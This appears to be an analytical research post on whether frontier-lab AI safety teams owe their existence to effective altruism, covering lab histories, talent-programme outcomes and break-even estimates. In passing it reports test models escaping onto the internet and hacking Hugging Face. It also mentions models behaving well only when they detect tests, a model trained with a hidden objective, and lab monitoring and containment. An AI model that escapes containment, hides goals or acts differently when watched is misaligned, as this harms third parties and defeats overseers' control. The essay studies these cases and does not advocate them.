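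Good judgement may become harder to replace as AI agents let each researcher run more experiments. Suppose Hanna chooses experiments that are 10% more useful than Tom's. If each of them can run ten experiments a year, hiring Hanna instead of Tom gives the lab the equivalent of one extra experiment a year. If agents let each of them run 200, it gives the lab the equivalent of 20.

Hiring has already begun to change. By July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety team allowed coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expected most people who didn't use them to fail. Kidd predicted that people who can manage others would probably become the most sought-after recruits within a year or two. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments.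 But in late 2025 they still mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda.

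## Whether the teams would have existed anyway

Hanna and Tom could compete for a job only because someone had already persuaded the lab to have an alignment team. Whether that would have happened without effective altruism depends on how much of the movement's history one supposes had not happened. 80,000 Hours dates from 2011 and MATS from the winter of 2021–22, but EA's donors and personal networks have had wider influence than its talent programmes. A few writers were warning about advanced AI before EA began in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and later published *Superintelligence* in 2014.

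People often call all of this "EA" because the groups came to share donors, conferences and even offices. But a careers charity can't be credited with persuading someone whom Yudkowsky convinced in 2003, before the charity existed.

### Google DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Legg was already worried about what they hoped to build. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had started, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. TIME reports that he first made this prediction years earlier. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

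EA's talent programmes came too late to have caused this concern, but the older community around the Singularity Institute may have encouraged it. Legg had won a $10,000 prize in the institute's name, and he and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first investors, through its annual conference. Legg was already working on the theory of machine intelligence when he won the prize, so it is better evidence that the institute had noticed him than that it had recruited him.

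Few other AI researchers seem to have shared his worry. Legg told TIME that he often raised the arrival of AGI and its risks with people to see their reactions, because many found the idea "completely bonkers". If the decision had been up to ordinary machine learning researchers, a company founded in 2010 would probably not have hired anyone to work on these risks for years.

Some of DeepMind's early safety researchers had the same doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who studies mathematical models of ideal intelligence. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 DeepMind paper on simple games that test whether an AI system behaves safely, had eight authors. Three of them, Legg, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, were current or former doctoral students of Hutter. A fourth, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The charity had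 close links with EA but was not a careers service or a fellowship. Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, whose ties to EA groups and 80,000 Hours are much clearer, joined a team that already existed.

DeepMind would therefore probably have had some safety researchers without the talent programmes, but it is less clear that it would have had 30 to 50 of them by 2024. A founder worried about safety can start a team, but the team also had to secure and keep positions within Google, which is easier when good candidates are applying.

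In 2011 Legg said the main obstacle to work on AI risk was cultural rather than financial. He expected this to change as the technology improved and people began to take seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes, though he feared that companies or governments might be in an arms race by then. On his view, a safety team would have formed eventually, but perhaps too late to do its most useful work.

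### OpenAI before it had a product

Sam Altman and Elon Musk, OpenAI's first co-chairs, had both publicly recommended *Superintelligence* before they launched the organisation in December 2015. The first research agenda its safety staff took up was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published in June 2016. Only one of the six worked at OpenAI; three were at Google, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley.

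"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" examined how ordinary machine learning systems, rather than superintelligent ones, could cause accidents. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its objective didn't account for vases, or switch off its camera because its reward depended on seeing no mess. This made safety look like a set of research problems that machine learning researchers could work on without holding unusual beliefs about the future.

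Amodei soon moved to OpenAI, and so did his co-author Paul Christiano. In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no products to sell, they worked with Leike and Legg at DeepMind on the method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

At about the same time, EA's largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, and explained its reasons in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Open Philanthropy received no shares. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other member for overseeing safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant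 depended mainly on this partnership. It hoped that working closely with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable and create better careers for people who wanted to do it.

The grant can't have started OpenAI's safety work, because Amodei and Christiano were already there. OpenAI had also made first contact, asking about money for safety research. But organisations tend to ask donors for what those donors like to fund, so OpenAI might have given the work less priority without a rich funder who cared about it. Both researchers were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Under the earlier rule for counting ties, these facts don't make them products of a talent programme, but they do show that the team began among people close to EA's main funder.

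*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argues that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant meant little to OpenAI financially, and that the lab gained a public endorsement from a funder concerned with AI safety. The post also calculates that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The grant was equal to 3% of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. However, OpenAI later said that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which would make the grant about a fifth of the money it actually received. The grant could have paid for many researchers, although its terms did not reserve any of it for safety.

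Outsiders can't tell what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board. One participant in an online discussion, who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to him, wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Another recalled hearing that his board seat had led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret. Neither named a decision that would have gone differently without him. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", but the public evidence isn't enough to answer that question.

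### Superalignment and its successors

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. They would test their methods partly by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the misalignment.

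The team combined OpenAI's existing alignment researchers with staff from elsewhere in the company. It also sought to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment. Sutskever had made his name in mainstream machine learning, so by 2023 at least one very senior person who didn't need EA's programmes wanted this team to exist. Researchers trained by the programmes may have helped persuade him, but the announcement doesn't describe how he came to his view.

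OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years, but the team never received that much. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. Spread evenly, it came to 5% of the 2023 total each year. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that would be less than 0.2% of the company's total after three years.

Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it got far less than the promised 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. Nobody had told the team whether to expect a steady 5% a year or most of the computing power in the final year. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

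Sutskever voted in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other groups. Most of Kahn's sources said that the team's difficulties had grown worse after the vote, and that without Sutskever it had nobody powerful enough to argue for its share of resources. One said that the team had been short of resources from the start. The majority's account implies that a quarrel among OpenAI's leaders damaged the team, but if the dissenter is right, OpenAI was reluctant to support the work even when its chief scientist was in charge of it.

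Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by promising to keep improving safety. But they emphasised testing the models OpenAI was building rather than theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe.

OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff several times since. In September 2024 it set up a mission alignment team, which Platformer later reported it had closed. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Such a leader can build safety into a model from the beginning, but must choose between safety and speed when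 they conflict.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for these areas.

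OpenAI kept employing safety staff after many of the people with the closest links to EA had left. It had about 200 in 2026, by Kolter's count. This is good evidence that the company no longer needs the movement to want a safety team. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would support the kind of research Superalignment did without the movement, because that team lost its leaders and its promised computing power. Some of the movement's influence may now be returning through the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, which has appointed Christiano to its board and to the safety committee that Kolter chairs.

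### Anthropic

Of the three companies' safety teams, Anthropic's are the hardest to imagine without EA, because concern about safety was a large part of why the founders started the company. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. They later married, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

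These connections came from work, friendship and family. Dario Amodei trained as a biophysicist and worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI, and he did not enter AI through a fellowship. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish came from physics, and Jack Clark was a journalist. A participant in a 2026 discussion among effective altruists described most of Anthropic's founders as deeply involved in the EA and rationalist communities, but Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

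EA-linked money mattered more than EA's training. Yudkowsky's writing had convinced Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that AI was dangerous, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made him one of EA's largest donors, led the second round, which raised $580 million in 2022. Without these investors, the founders might have turned to ordinary venture capitalists, who would surely have met with people who had built GPT-3. But venture capitalists might have asked for products sooner and tolerated less research.

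Even if Anthropic owed its existence to EA, it would be wrong to credit the movement with every safety job there. If, for example, Anthropic had 100 safety staff and 60 of them would otherwise be doing similar work at OpenAI or DeepMind, the field would have only 40 fewer people in these jobs without the company. Several of Anthropic's founders had been doing safety research at OpenAI, and Leike joined Anthropic after Superalignment ended. Anthropic's effect could still be large, because a safety team may get more done under a chief executive who wants its work than the same people would at a company that turns down their requests for chips.

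Anthropic's interpretability team grew out of work Olah had begun elsewhere. At Google in 2015, he and his colleagues published dreamlike pictures that showed what a neural network had learned to recognise. He later led interpretability research at OpenAI, where his team traced small circuits of neurons, and he brought the approach to Anthropic as a co-founder. He had attended an EA conference by 2015, but he was already at Google, and MATS did not start for another six years. EA's programmes may have helped to staff this research and encouraged Olah to see it as safety work, but they did not teach him how to do it.

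### The commercial case

The strongest reason to think the labs would have set up safety teams without EA is that much of the teams' work improves the labs' products. A chatbot that ignores instructions, invents facts or explains how to make a nerve agent is hard to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. That improvement took only tens of thousands of human judgements, which gave OpenAI enough commercial reason to continue the work without encouragement from philanthropists.

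Customers and governments also want testing. A bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts without some assurance about what the agent will do. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies with the most advanced models to assess several large-scale risks, including loss of human control. But regulators learned about that risk partly from researchers whom EA donors had supported, so the rules can't show what would have happened without the movement.

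Commercial demand cannot explain the teams' early history either. Amodei and Christiano were working on human feedback at OpenAI three years before the company sold access to a model and five years before ChatGPT. The method became valuable because researchers worried about safety had developed it before there was a market for it. Someone else might have developed it later, since the idea of learning from human preferences was not new.

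Some safety research still offers a company little reward. Customers notice when a model ignores a request, but they can't tell whether it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. If such deception would not appear until models became much more powerful, a company that paid to study it today might see no benefit for years. OpenAI drew this distinction in a 2023 announcement that described Superalignment's work as separate from its efforts to make ChatGPT safe. Superalignment lost out when the two kinds of work had to compete for chips.

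That argument has become weaker as losing control of models has become a legal and commercial problem as well as a prediction. In the summer of 2026, Constantin reports, models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company admitted that it could not yet make these documents as rigorous as those of the aviation or nuclear industries. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containing models during research and monitoring them when staff used them, as well as preventing misuse by customers.

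Commercial incentives might therefore have led the labs to set up similar teams several years later. Suppose that a lab set up a team of 20 in 2017 and would otherwise have done so in 2024. A comparison of headcounts at the end of 2026 would find 20 people either way, but the team set up in 2017 would have done 200 researcher-years of work by then, rather than 60.

It is unclear how much the additional 140 researcher-years were worth. Research on the small models of 2017 may have taught people little about the models of 2026, but it gave some researchers years of practice before the labs needed experienced team leaders, who are now in short supply.

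### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability research is a good test of the commercial argument because it appeals both to people who fear deceptive AI and to customers who want to know why an AI system made a decision. In the same 2026 discussion among effective altruists, one sceptic argued that AI companies would have paid for it anyway, since their customers do not want a black box. The sceptic made a similar point about research on monitoring and containing AI systems, which any company trying to sell a reliable product would need.

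There is some historical support for the argument that the teams would have existed anyway, because other institutions saw the need to explain AI's decisions without EA's prompting. DARPA, the American military's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2017 because soldiers and analysts needed to know when to trust a machine's advice. Universities were also studying how to explain the decisions of neural networks.

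However, an explanation that satisfies a customer may be of little use in detecting deception. A bank that wants to know why its model refused a loan may need only a short list of the applicant's debts and missed payments, but safety researchers trying to find out whether a model is hiding a goal may have to work out what thousands of its internal features do. Companies clearly pay for the first kind of explanation. It is less certain that anyone would have paid Olah's team to spend years on the second before it had a practical use.

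Another participant replied to the sceptic by citing an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and they found the objective. The fourth could only ask the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find it. The sceptic thought the exercise was artificial and compared it to killing cancer cells in a petri dish.

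A third person pointed out that the two were arguing about different things. The experiment was evidence that interpretability could be useful, but the sceptic had also asked whether the safety community had made it start earlier or grow faster. The sceptic's opponent responded by comparing how often other researchers had cited each company's recent interpretability papers with the company's rating on an AI safety website. He expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to rank ahead of OpenAI, and all three far ahead of everyone else, under almost any definition of interpretability.

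This evidence is useful but not conclusive. The counts came from a quick search of a database that missed some of Anthropic's papers. If the website gave companies credit for publishing safety research, the two measures would automatically rise together. The ranking fits the view that worried researchers made interpretability grow faster, since a commercial need for explanations should have affected Meta and Microsoft too. It also fits the view that companies with better researchers published more of everything.

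### Labs with weaker ties to EA

Companies with few links to EA also have safety teams, as one would expect if commercial incentives were enough to produce them, but the teams differ in size and purpose.

| Developer | What the company has done | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Reported over 400 people working on "responsible AI" in 2024, more than half of them full-time | Its February 2025 framework covers models that can act with a high degree of autonomy |
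| Meta | Moved most of its Responsible AI team into its generative AI group in 2023 | Its February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control |
| xAI | Had two or three safety staff, according to Mentat's summary of Olson's column | Its August 2025 framework includes a test of whether models lie |
| DeepSeek | Published safety tests of its R1 model in 2025 | It had no public framework at the end of that year |

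Microsoft's 400 "responsible AI" staff show that a company can employ hundreds of people on safety, in a broad sense, for ordinary business reasons. Its ethics committee dates from 2017, about as early as OpenAI's alignment research. But "responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and harmful content, so most of the 400 would not count as alignment researchers. Meta's example suggests that a large company may also put such staff in its product groups. None of these companies has published a count that can be fairly compared with McAleese's estimates for the three labs.

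The pattern is roughly what one would expect if commercial incentives had led to work on product safety and EA had added research on deception and loss of control, but it could also arise in other ways. People who worry about AI choose employers who seem to share their worry. One researcher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025 wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety. Anthropic's many ties to EA are therefore partly a result of its interest in safety, and treating them all as a cause of that interest would overstate the movement's effect.

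Other influences make the effect look too small, because companies with few EA ties have borrowed from the same community. xAI's safety adviser is Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. He credits 80,000 Hours with helping to turn his career towards AI safety, although he does not consider himself an advocate of EA. His nonprofit also helped to develop the test xAI uses for lying. Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's own work on advanced AI, founded DeepMind with Legg. These companies would also have been different without EA, so they can't show what the industry would have looked like without it.

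Governments also pushed the companies in the same direction. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. They might never have written these documents if only customers had asked for them. Chinese developers also face strict rules on what their models may output, which gives them a reason to employ safety staff apart from any concern about losing control of AI.

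The companies differ in other ways that could matter as much as EA. xAI was founded only in 2023. Meta released many of its models free for anyone to alter, which limited what its staff could monitor afterwards. A comparison of three labs with four very different companies is too small for any statistical adjustment to separate these influences.

One way to avoid some of these difficulties is to compare a single company before and after a group of safety researchers leaves. Within weeks of Anthropic's founders leaving OpenAI, OpenAI recruited Leike from DeepMind to lead alignment. When Leike left, it reorganised the work but did not abandon it. These cases suggest that by 2021 OpenAI wanted an alignment team whoever was leading it. But OpenAI could replace the team's leader so quickly because another lab had already trained one, and it may not have been able to do so in 2016.

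The labs hold better evidence on this question than outsiders do. Their records should show who first asked for safety posts and why, and whether the company agreed because of product needs, regulators or its own researchers' convictions. If managers approved the posts mainly because valued researchers threatened to leave, EA's influence on those researchers would matter a great deal, even if the lab's executives had never encountered EA's ideas about AI risk.

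## Programme graduates who went into capabilities work

After her fellowship, Hanna might have joined the lab's pretraining team instead of its alignment team. MATS could still count her among its graduates at a frontier lab, but she would be helping to make the models more powerful. Someone who only wants to know how the programmes changed the safety teams can leave her out, because the alignment team would be no smaller than if she had never heard of MATS. A funder has more reason to consider her, because it paid for her training to make AI less dangerous and may have made it more dangerous.

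### Alumni in capabilities jobs

In MATS's 2024 survey of its early alumni, 1.4% of the 72 respondents, or one person, said they were "working/interning on AI capabilities". But MATS lists three alumni in this category, and when it first published the results, it listed five and gave the share as 7%.

Kidd explains the difference in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. MATS removed two of the five because they had not finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24, the survey's cut-off. Two of the other three first answered in September 2024, too late for MATS to include them in its statistics. Including them would make the share 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. Kidd considers that figure misleading because it would leave out several other alumni who also answered late. His objection is reasonable, though MATS could have avoided the problem by adding every late reply.

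The three people's own descriptions of their jobs are more informative than the percentage. One worked on the "Pretraining team at Anthropic", which is plainly capabilities work. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was working at a business incubator on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Kidd says that some alumni on the labs' safety teams also ticked both the alignment and the capabilities boxes, so the survey's categories overlap.

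About 85 alumni never replied, and people who left for pretraining teams may be reluctant to tell a safety charity. If one in ten of the non-respondents had gone into capabilities work, the share among all early alumni would be about 6%.

The compilation of 647 fellowship profiles places about 30 people (4.5%) at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That group could include policy analysts or security engineers, so the figure may overstate how many are building more powerful models at the labs. It also omits anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company.

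The least flattering figure for MATS, which seems to come from MATS itself, is eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. In March 2026, Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* prompted a discussion of whether talent programmes feed the labs' capabilities teams. One commenter, who wrote of "our alumni" and so evidently works at MATS, gave the ratio and said it came from the programme's long-term career data. The comment doesn't give the number of people in the data or explain how MATS classified their jobs.

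The 2024 survey found 35 people in alignment jobs for every one in capabilities, or 56 if independent researchers are included. If about 80% of alumni work in safety or security, as MATS says, then at a ratio of 8 to 1 another 10% work in capabilities, seven times the share in the survey. Some early alumni may have changed jobs since 2024, and the survey probably missed others.

The new ratio is roughly consistent with the 647 profiles. A tenth of the 218 MATS fellows among them is 22, which would be most of the 30 people at labs outside the safety teams. One would expect MATS to supply most of that group, since many of the other programmes focus on policy.

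Similar figures for other organisations are hard to find, but at least one case is well known. In April 2025, three former employees of Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving has funded, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, and its stated aim is to automate all work. Epoch is a research group, not a talent programme, so its former staff belong in the separate category for people who worked at a grantee. But a funder that takes credit when former Epoch staff join a safety team should also count those who founded Mechanize.

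### The break-even sum

With eight MATS graduates in safety work for every one in capabilities work, the programme does harm overall only if a graduate in capabilities work does more than eight times as much harm as a graduate in safety work does good.

In May 2023, MATS guessed that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety research had more easy discoveries left to make. The commenter from MATS who gave the 8 to 1 ratio in 2026 thought that one new safety researcher probably offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though 10 "isn't crazy". Eight safety graduates would then offset 40 to 80 capabilities researchers on the 2023 estimate, and 800 on the later one.

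These estimates are for median researchers. The alumni who joined Anthropic's pretraining team helped build some of the most capable models in the world, and each of them probably sped up AI more than a median researcher did. But to cancel out eight safety graduates, each would have to speed it up at least 40 times as much as a median researcher, which is hard to believe of an ordinary member of a large team.

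Another participant in the 2026 discussion used made-up round numbers to show why safety work might matter more. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1, which the participant thought much better. But a better ratio doesn't guarantee a safer world, because the extra capabilities researchers may leave everyone else with less time to make AI safe.

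The same numbers give a rough estimate of the lost time. If AI progresses in proportion to the number of people working on capabilities, one more person speeds it up by 0.01%, so a year of their work brings dangerous AI nearly an hour closer. The 1,000 safety researchers each lose that time, which adds up to a tenth of a researcher-year. An extra safety researcher adds a full researcher-year over the same period, enough to offset ten extra capabilities researchers.

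The figure would rise from ten to 100 only if an extra capabilities researcher mattered a tenth as much. This could be true if labs are short of computing power rather than staff. But the calculation leaves out everything else people could do with more time, such as passing laws, so it may understate the harm of capabilities work.

A ratio of jobs also isn't a ratio of effects. Some of the safety graduates would have worked on safety without MATS, and some of the capabilities graduates would have worked on capabilities. Allowing for both gives:

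- break-even point = 8 × share of safety graduates who would not otherwise do safety work ÷ share of capabilities graduates who would not otherwise do capabilities work

| Safety graduates who would not otherwise do safety work | Capabilities graduates who would not otherwise do capabilities work | Break-even point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 10% | 24 |
| 30% | 30% | 8 |
| 20% | 80% | 2 |

In the last row, MATS would do net harm if each capabilities graduate did just over twice as much harm as each safety graduate did good. The formula also leaves out the benefit of drawing people away from capabilities work. When a fellow who would otherwise have joined a pretraining team goes into safety, the field gains a safety researcher and the lab loses a capabilities researcher, at least until it finds a replacement.

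MATS argued in 2023 that the share in the second column was low. The median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, so most would have ended up working in AI anyway. MATS also tried to put off people who just wanted a way into the industry. It advertised mainly through AI safety and EA channels, asked applicants hard questions about AI safety, and paid much less than technology companies pay interns. Kidd has described accepting low pay as a "costly signal" that someone shares the programme's aims.

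This argument has two weaknesses. First, working somewhere in AI is very different from working at a frontier lab. A fellow who would otherwise have written recommendation software for a shop might join Anthropic's pretraining team because of a paper written at MATS and a reference from a mentor there. Second, a programme that recruits mainly from EA and AI safety circles will attract people who were likely to work on safety anyway, which also lowers the share in the first column.

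### Safety research that speeds up AI

The 8 to 1 ratio rests on the assumption that a safety job makes AI safer. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compared capabilities research to making a plane's engine faster and safety research to steering. In his analogy, once people trust the plane to land where they want to go, they board it and then want a faster engine.

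His example was training models with human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT possible. Kidd puts the odds that this sped up AI unnecessarily at 50-50. He thinks someone else would soon have done it, and that the safety field was too small to do much with an extra year or two before ChatGPT. Larger models also made some safety research possible, such as experiments in which AI systems debate each other.

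How much the lost time mattered depends on why the safety field grew. If it grew because ChatGPT drew attention to AI, as Kidd believes, an earlier ChatGPT also brought that growth forward, and the world lost only a year or two of work by a handful of people. If the field would have grown at the same pace anyway, because the programmes kept training people, the world loses the last year or two of work before dangerous AI arrives, when the field is at its largest.

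A commenter in the 2026 discussion raised a harsher objection, that some alignment research makes today's models reliable enough to sell without helping to control much more powerful ones. If companies release stronger models as soon as current methods are just good enough to handle them, better methods may only let companies release models faster. The commenter would count such research as capabilities work, but no longer believed the most extreme version of the argument.

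If half of the eight safety graduates do work of this kind and are counted as capabilities graduates, the ratio of safety to capabilities graduates falls from 8:1 to 4:5. The programme then does net harm unless a safety graduate does more good than a capabilities graduate does harm. Reclassifying about 44% of the safety graduates would make the two groups equal. An outsider can't estimate the true percentage from job titles, and researchers disagree about which kinds of alignment work will still be useful when models are much more capable.

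Another participant preferred to judge programmes by the incentives their graduates face. In their view, a good programme puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening with AI, and a bad one puts them where the incentives favour building more powerful systems or gaining power themselves. By this test, a place on a lab's safety team could count against a programme. The participant hoped that recent recruitment efforts would produce few new lab employees.

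### Exceptional people and changes of job

One graduate can matter more than all the others, and an average can hide this. In the earlier sum, with 1,000 safety researchers in the world, the field loses more than eight researcher-years for every year worked by someone who speeds up AI by more than 0.8%, which outweighs the work of eight safety graduates. An ordinary engineer on a pretraining team won't come close to 0.8%, but someone who invents a better way of training models, or starts a successful AI company, might exceed it.

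A survey of 72 alumni cannot rule out such a person. If one graduate in 500 were exceptional in this way, a sample of 72 would include none of them about 87% of the time. The survey could equally miss a graduate who might discover a safety method that every lab adopts. Bergal accepts that talent programmes can do harm by "empowering individuals who ultimately make the ecosystem worse", and she counts Sam Bankman-Fried's actions among the movement's substantial negatives. Her best guess is still that the good has greatly outweighed the harm.

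Graduates also change jobs, and because far more of them start in safety, the ratio of safety to capabilities graduates can change even if only a small share of the safety graduates move to capabilities. If 3% of them moved each year and nobody moved back, a ratio of 8 to 1 would fall to about 3 to 1 after five years. To keep the ratio steady, 24% of the capabilities graduates would have to move to safety in the first year.

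People who know the labs disagree about how often safety staff are drawn into product or capabilities work. In a 2024 argument about jobs at OpenAI, one participant had heard that safety staff there were under a lot of pressure to make their work useful for products. Another replied that people who joined to research catastrophic risks were basically never moved to product or capabilities work against their will. A third thought the change was usually more gradual, because the boundary is unclear and a new engineer can refuse a manager's requests only so many times. This participant had a friend who was convinced that their work at OpenAI was good alignment research, but who, a few months after leaving, was appalled by concerns they had earlier dismissed.

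Graduates may also move from capabilities work to safety. Someone on a pretraining team who has spent twelve weeks at MATS may take a warning sign more seriously than a colleague who hasn't, and may be quicker to switch to safety. They may also use what they learned at MATS to build better models. MATS's long-term data should show how many alumni have moved each way, and publishing those numbers would be more useful than publishing a single ratio.

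### Lab jobs on the 80,000 Hours board

MATS selects its fellows, but anyone can apply for a job on the 80,000 Hours board. The charity told readers that its staff had hand-picked the jobs to help them work on the world's most pressing problems. One critic wrote to it privately to complain that its AI safety listings included jobs at OpenAI in IT support and general software engineering, and jobs at Anthropic for a product manager and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian". Nine months later the critic published the letter and reported that 80,000 Hours had removed one of the jobs, a software engineering post that looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement.

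The argument intensified after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, called on the charity and similar organisations to stop advertising any OpenAI jobs, arguing that the company had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritise preventing catastrophe. Raemon also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, but thought the case for removing them was less clear.

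The manager of the job board replied that 80,000 Hours had also lost confidence in OpenAI and had already tightened its rules. The board used to list jobs with a looser connection to safety, but now accepted only direct safety work and information security. The manager argued that security jobs were worth doing even at a reckless company, since the world is better off if nobody steals its models. Listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer, and each lab's listings linked to the charity's article on working at AI companies.

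Many readers were unconvinced and said that people who trust 80,000 Hours would take a listing as a recommendation, whatever the staff intended. One person who runs local AI safety groups considered telling members not to trust the charity's advice until it put warnings on its job board. Another participant was only 55% confident that a typical OpenAI "safety" job had much to do with preventing catastrophe, and 25% confident that it would do more good than harm in that respect. Someone else thought the 55% was too low for jobs whose advertisements clearly described research on controlling advanced AI.

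Defenders of 80,000 Hours' listings for OpenAI jobs also argued that the company would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for them to go to people who cared about safety. A critic replied that OpenAI was the world's most famous AI company, and that anyone who needed 80,000 Hours to tell them about its jobs was unlikely to do much good there.

If the critic is right that suitable candidates would find these jobs anyway, the listings can't have added many people to OpenAI's capabilities teams either. They could still do harm by making the company look more trustworthy, or by persuading someone who already knew about the jobs to apply. The charity's public totals don't help, because they combine all kinds of jobs at each lab. Separate figures for safety, security and other work, before and after the rules changed, would show how many people the board had helped into jobs that 80,000 Hours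 would no longer list.

80,000 Hours now says on its page about OpenAI that it is "only confident in recommending" the company's safety and security jobs, although the heading above the list also mentions policy. It invites readers who receive an offer to ask for career advice. It says it lists the jobs because OpenAI might create AGI within the next decade, which could make this work extremely important. The EA movement's *Opportunities Board* has not followed Raemon's advice either. It has advertised an alignment research job at OpenAI as a way to have "direct high impact on an important cause".

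### The founding of the labs

Another comment in the 2026 discussion raised a much larger possible harm. The commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, all three labs resulted from efforts to draw people into work on existential risk, and that if those efforts are responsible for the labs, they have "probably been strongly net negative to date". The commenter was unsure whether the labs' founding should count.

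Responsibility for the founding of the three labs varies by organisation. MATS bears none, because it ran its first programme after all three labs already existed. 80,000 Hours could not have contributed to the founding of DeepMind, which is a year older. Coefficient Giving bears more responsibility because it made an early grant to OpenAI. The founding of all three labs could reasonably be counted only against the whole community of people worried about AI, including the writers and donors who came before the programmes.

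Two replies in the 2026 discussion argued that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits as broadly. The community that helped to start the labs also spent years warning about AI when few others did. When governments and the public began to worry, they could turn to people who had long taken the problem seriously. One reply said this may have outweighed any harm the labs did by speeding up AI, but accepted that the overall effect could plausibly be negative. The other doubted that slower AI development would have gained much useful time, because people would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them.

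The two sides would need to settle how much the movement sped up dangerous AI and how many people would have worked on safety without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that dangerous AI would have been ten years away without the movement, and that the movement cut this to eight by helping to found the labs. If 1,000 people work on safety throughout, they will do 8,000 researcher-years of work before it arrives. If there had been no movement and only 100 safety researchers, they would have done 1,000 researcher-years in ten years. On this measure, the movement reduced the total safety work only if more than 800 people would have worked on safety without it.

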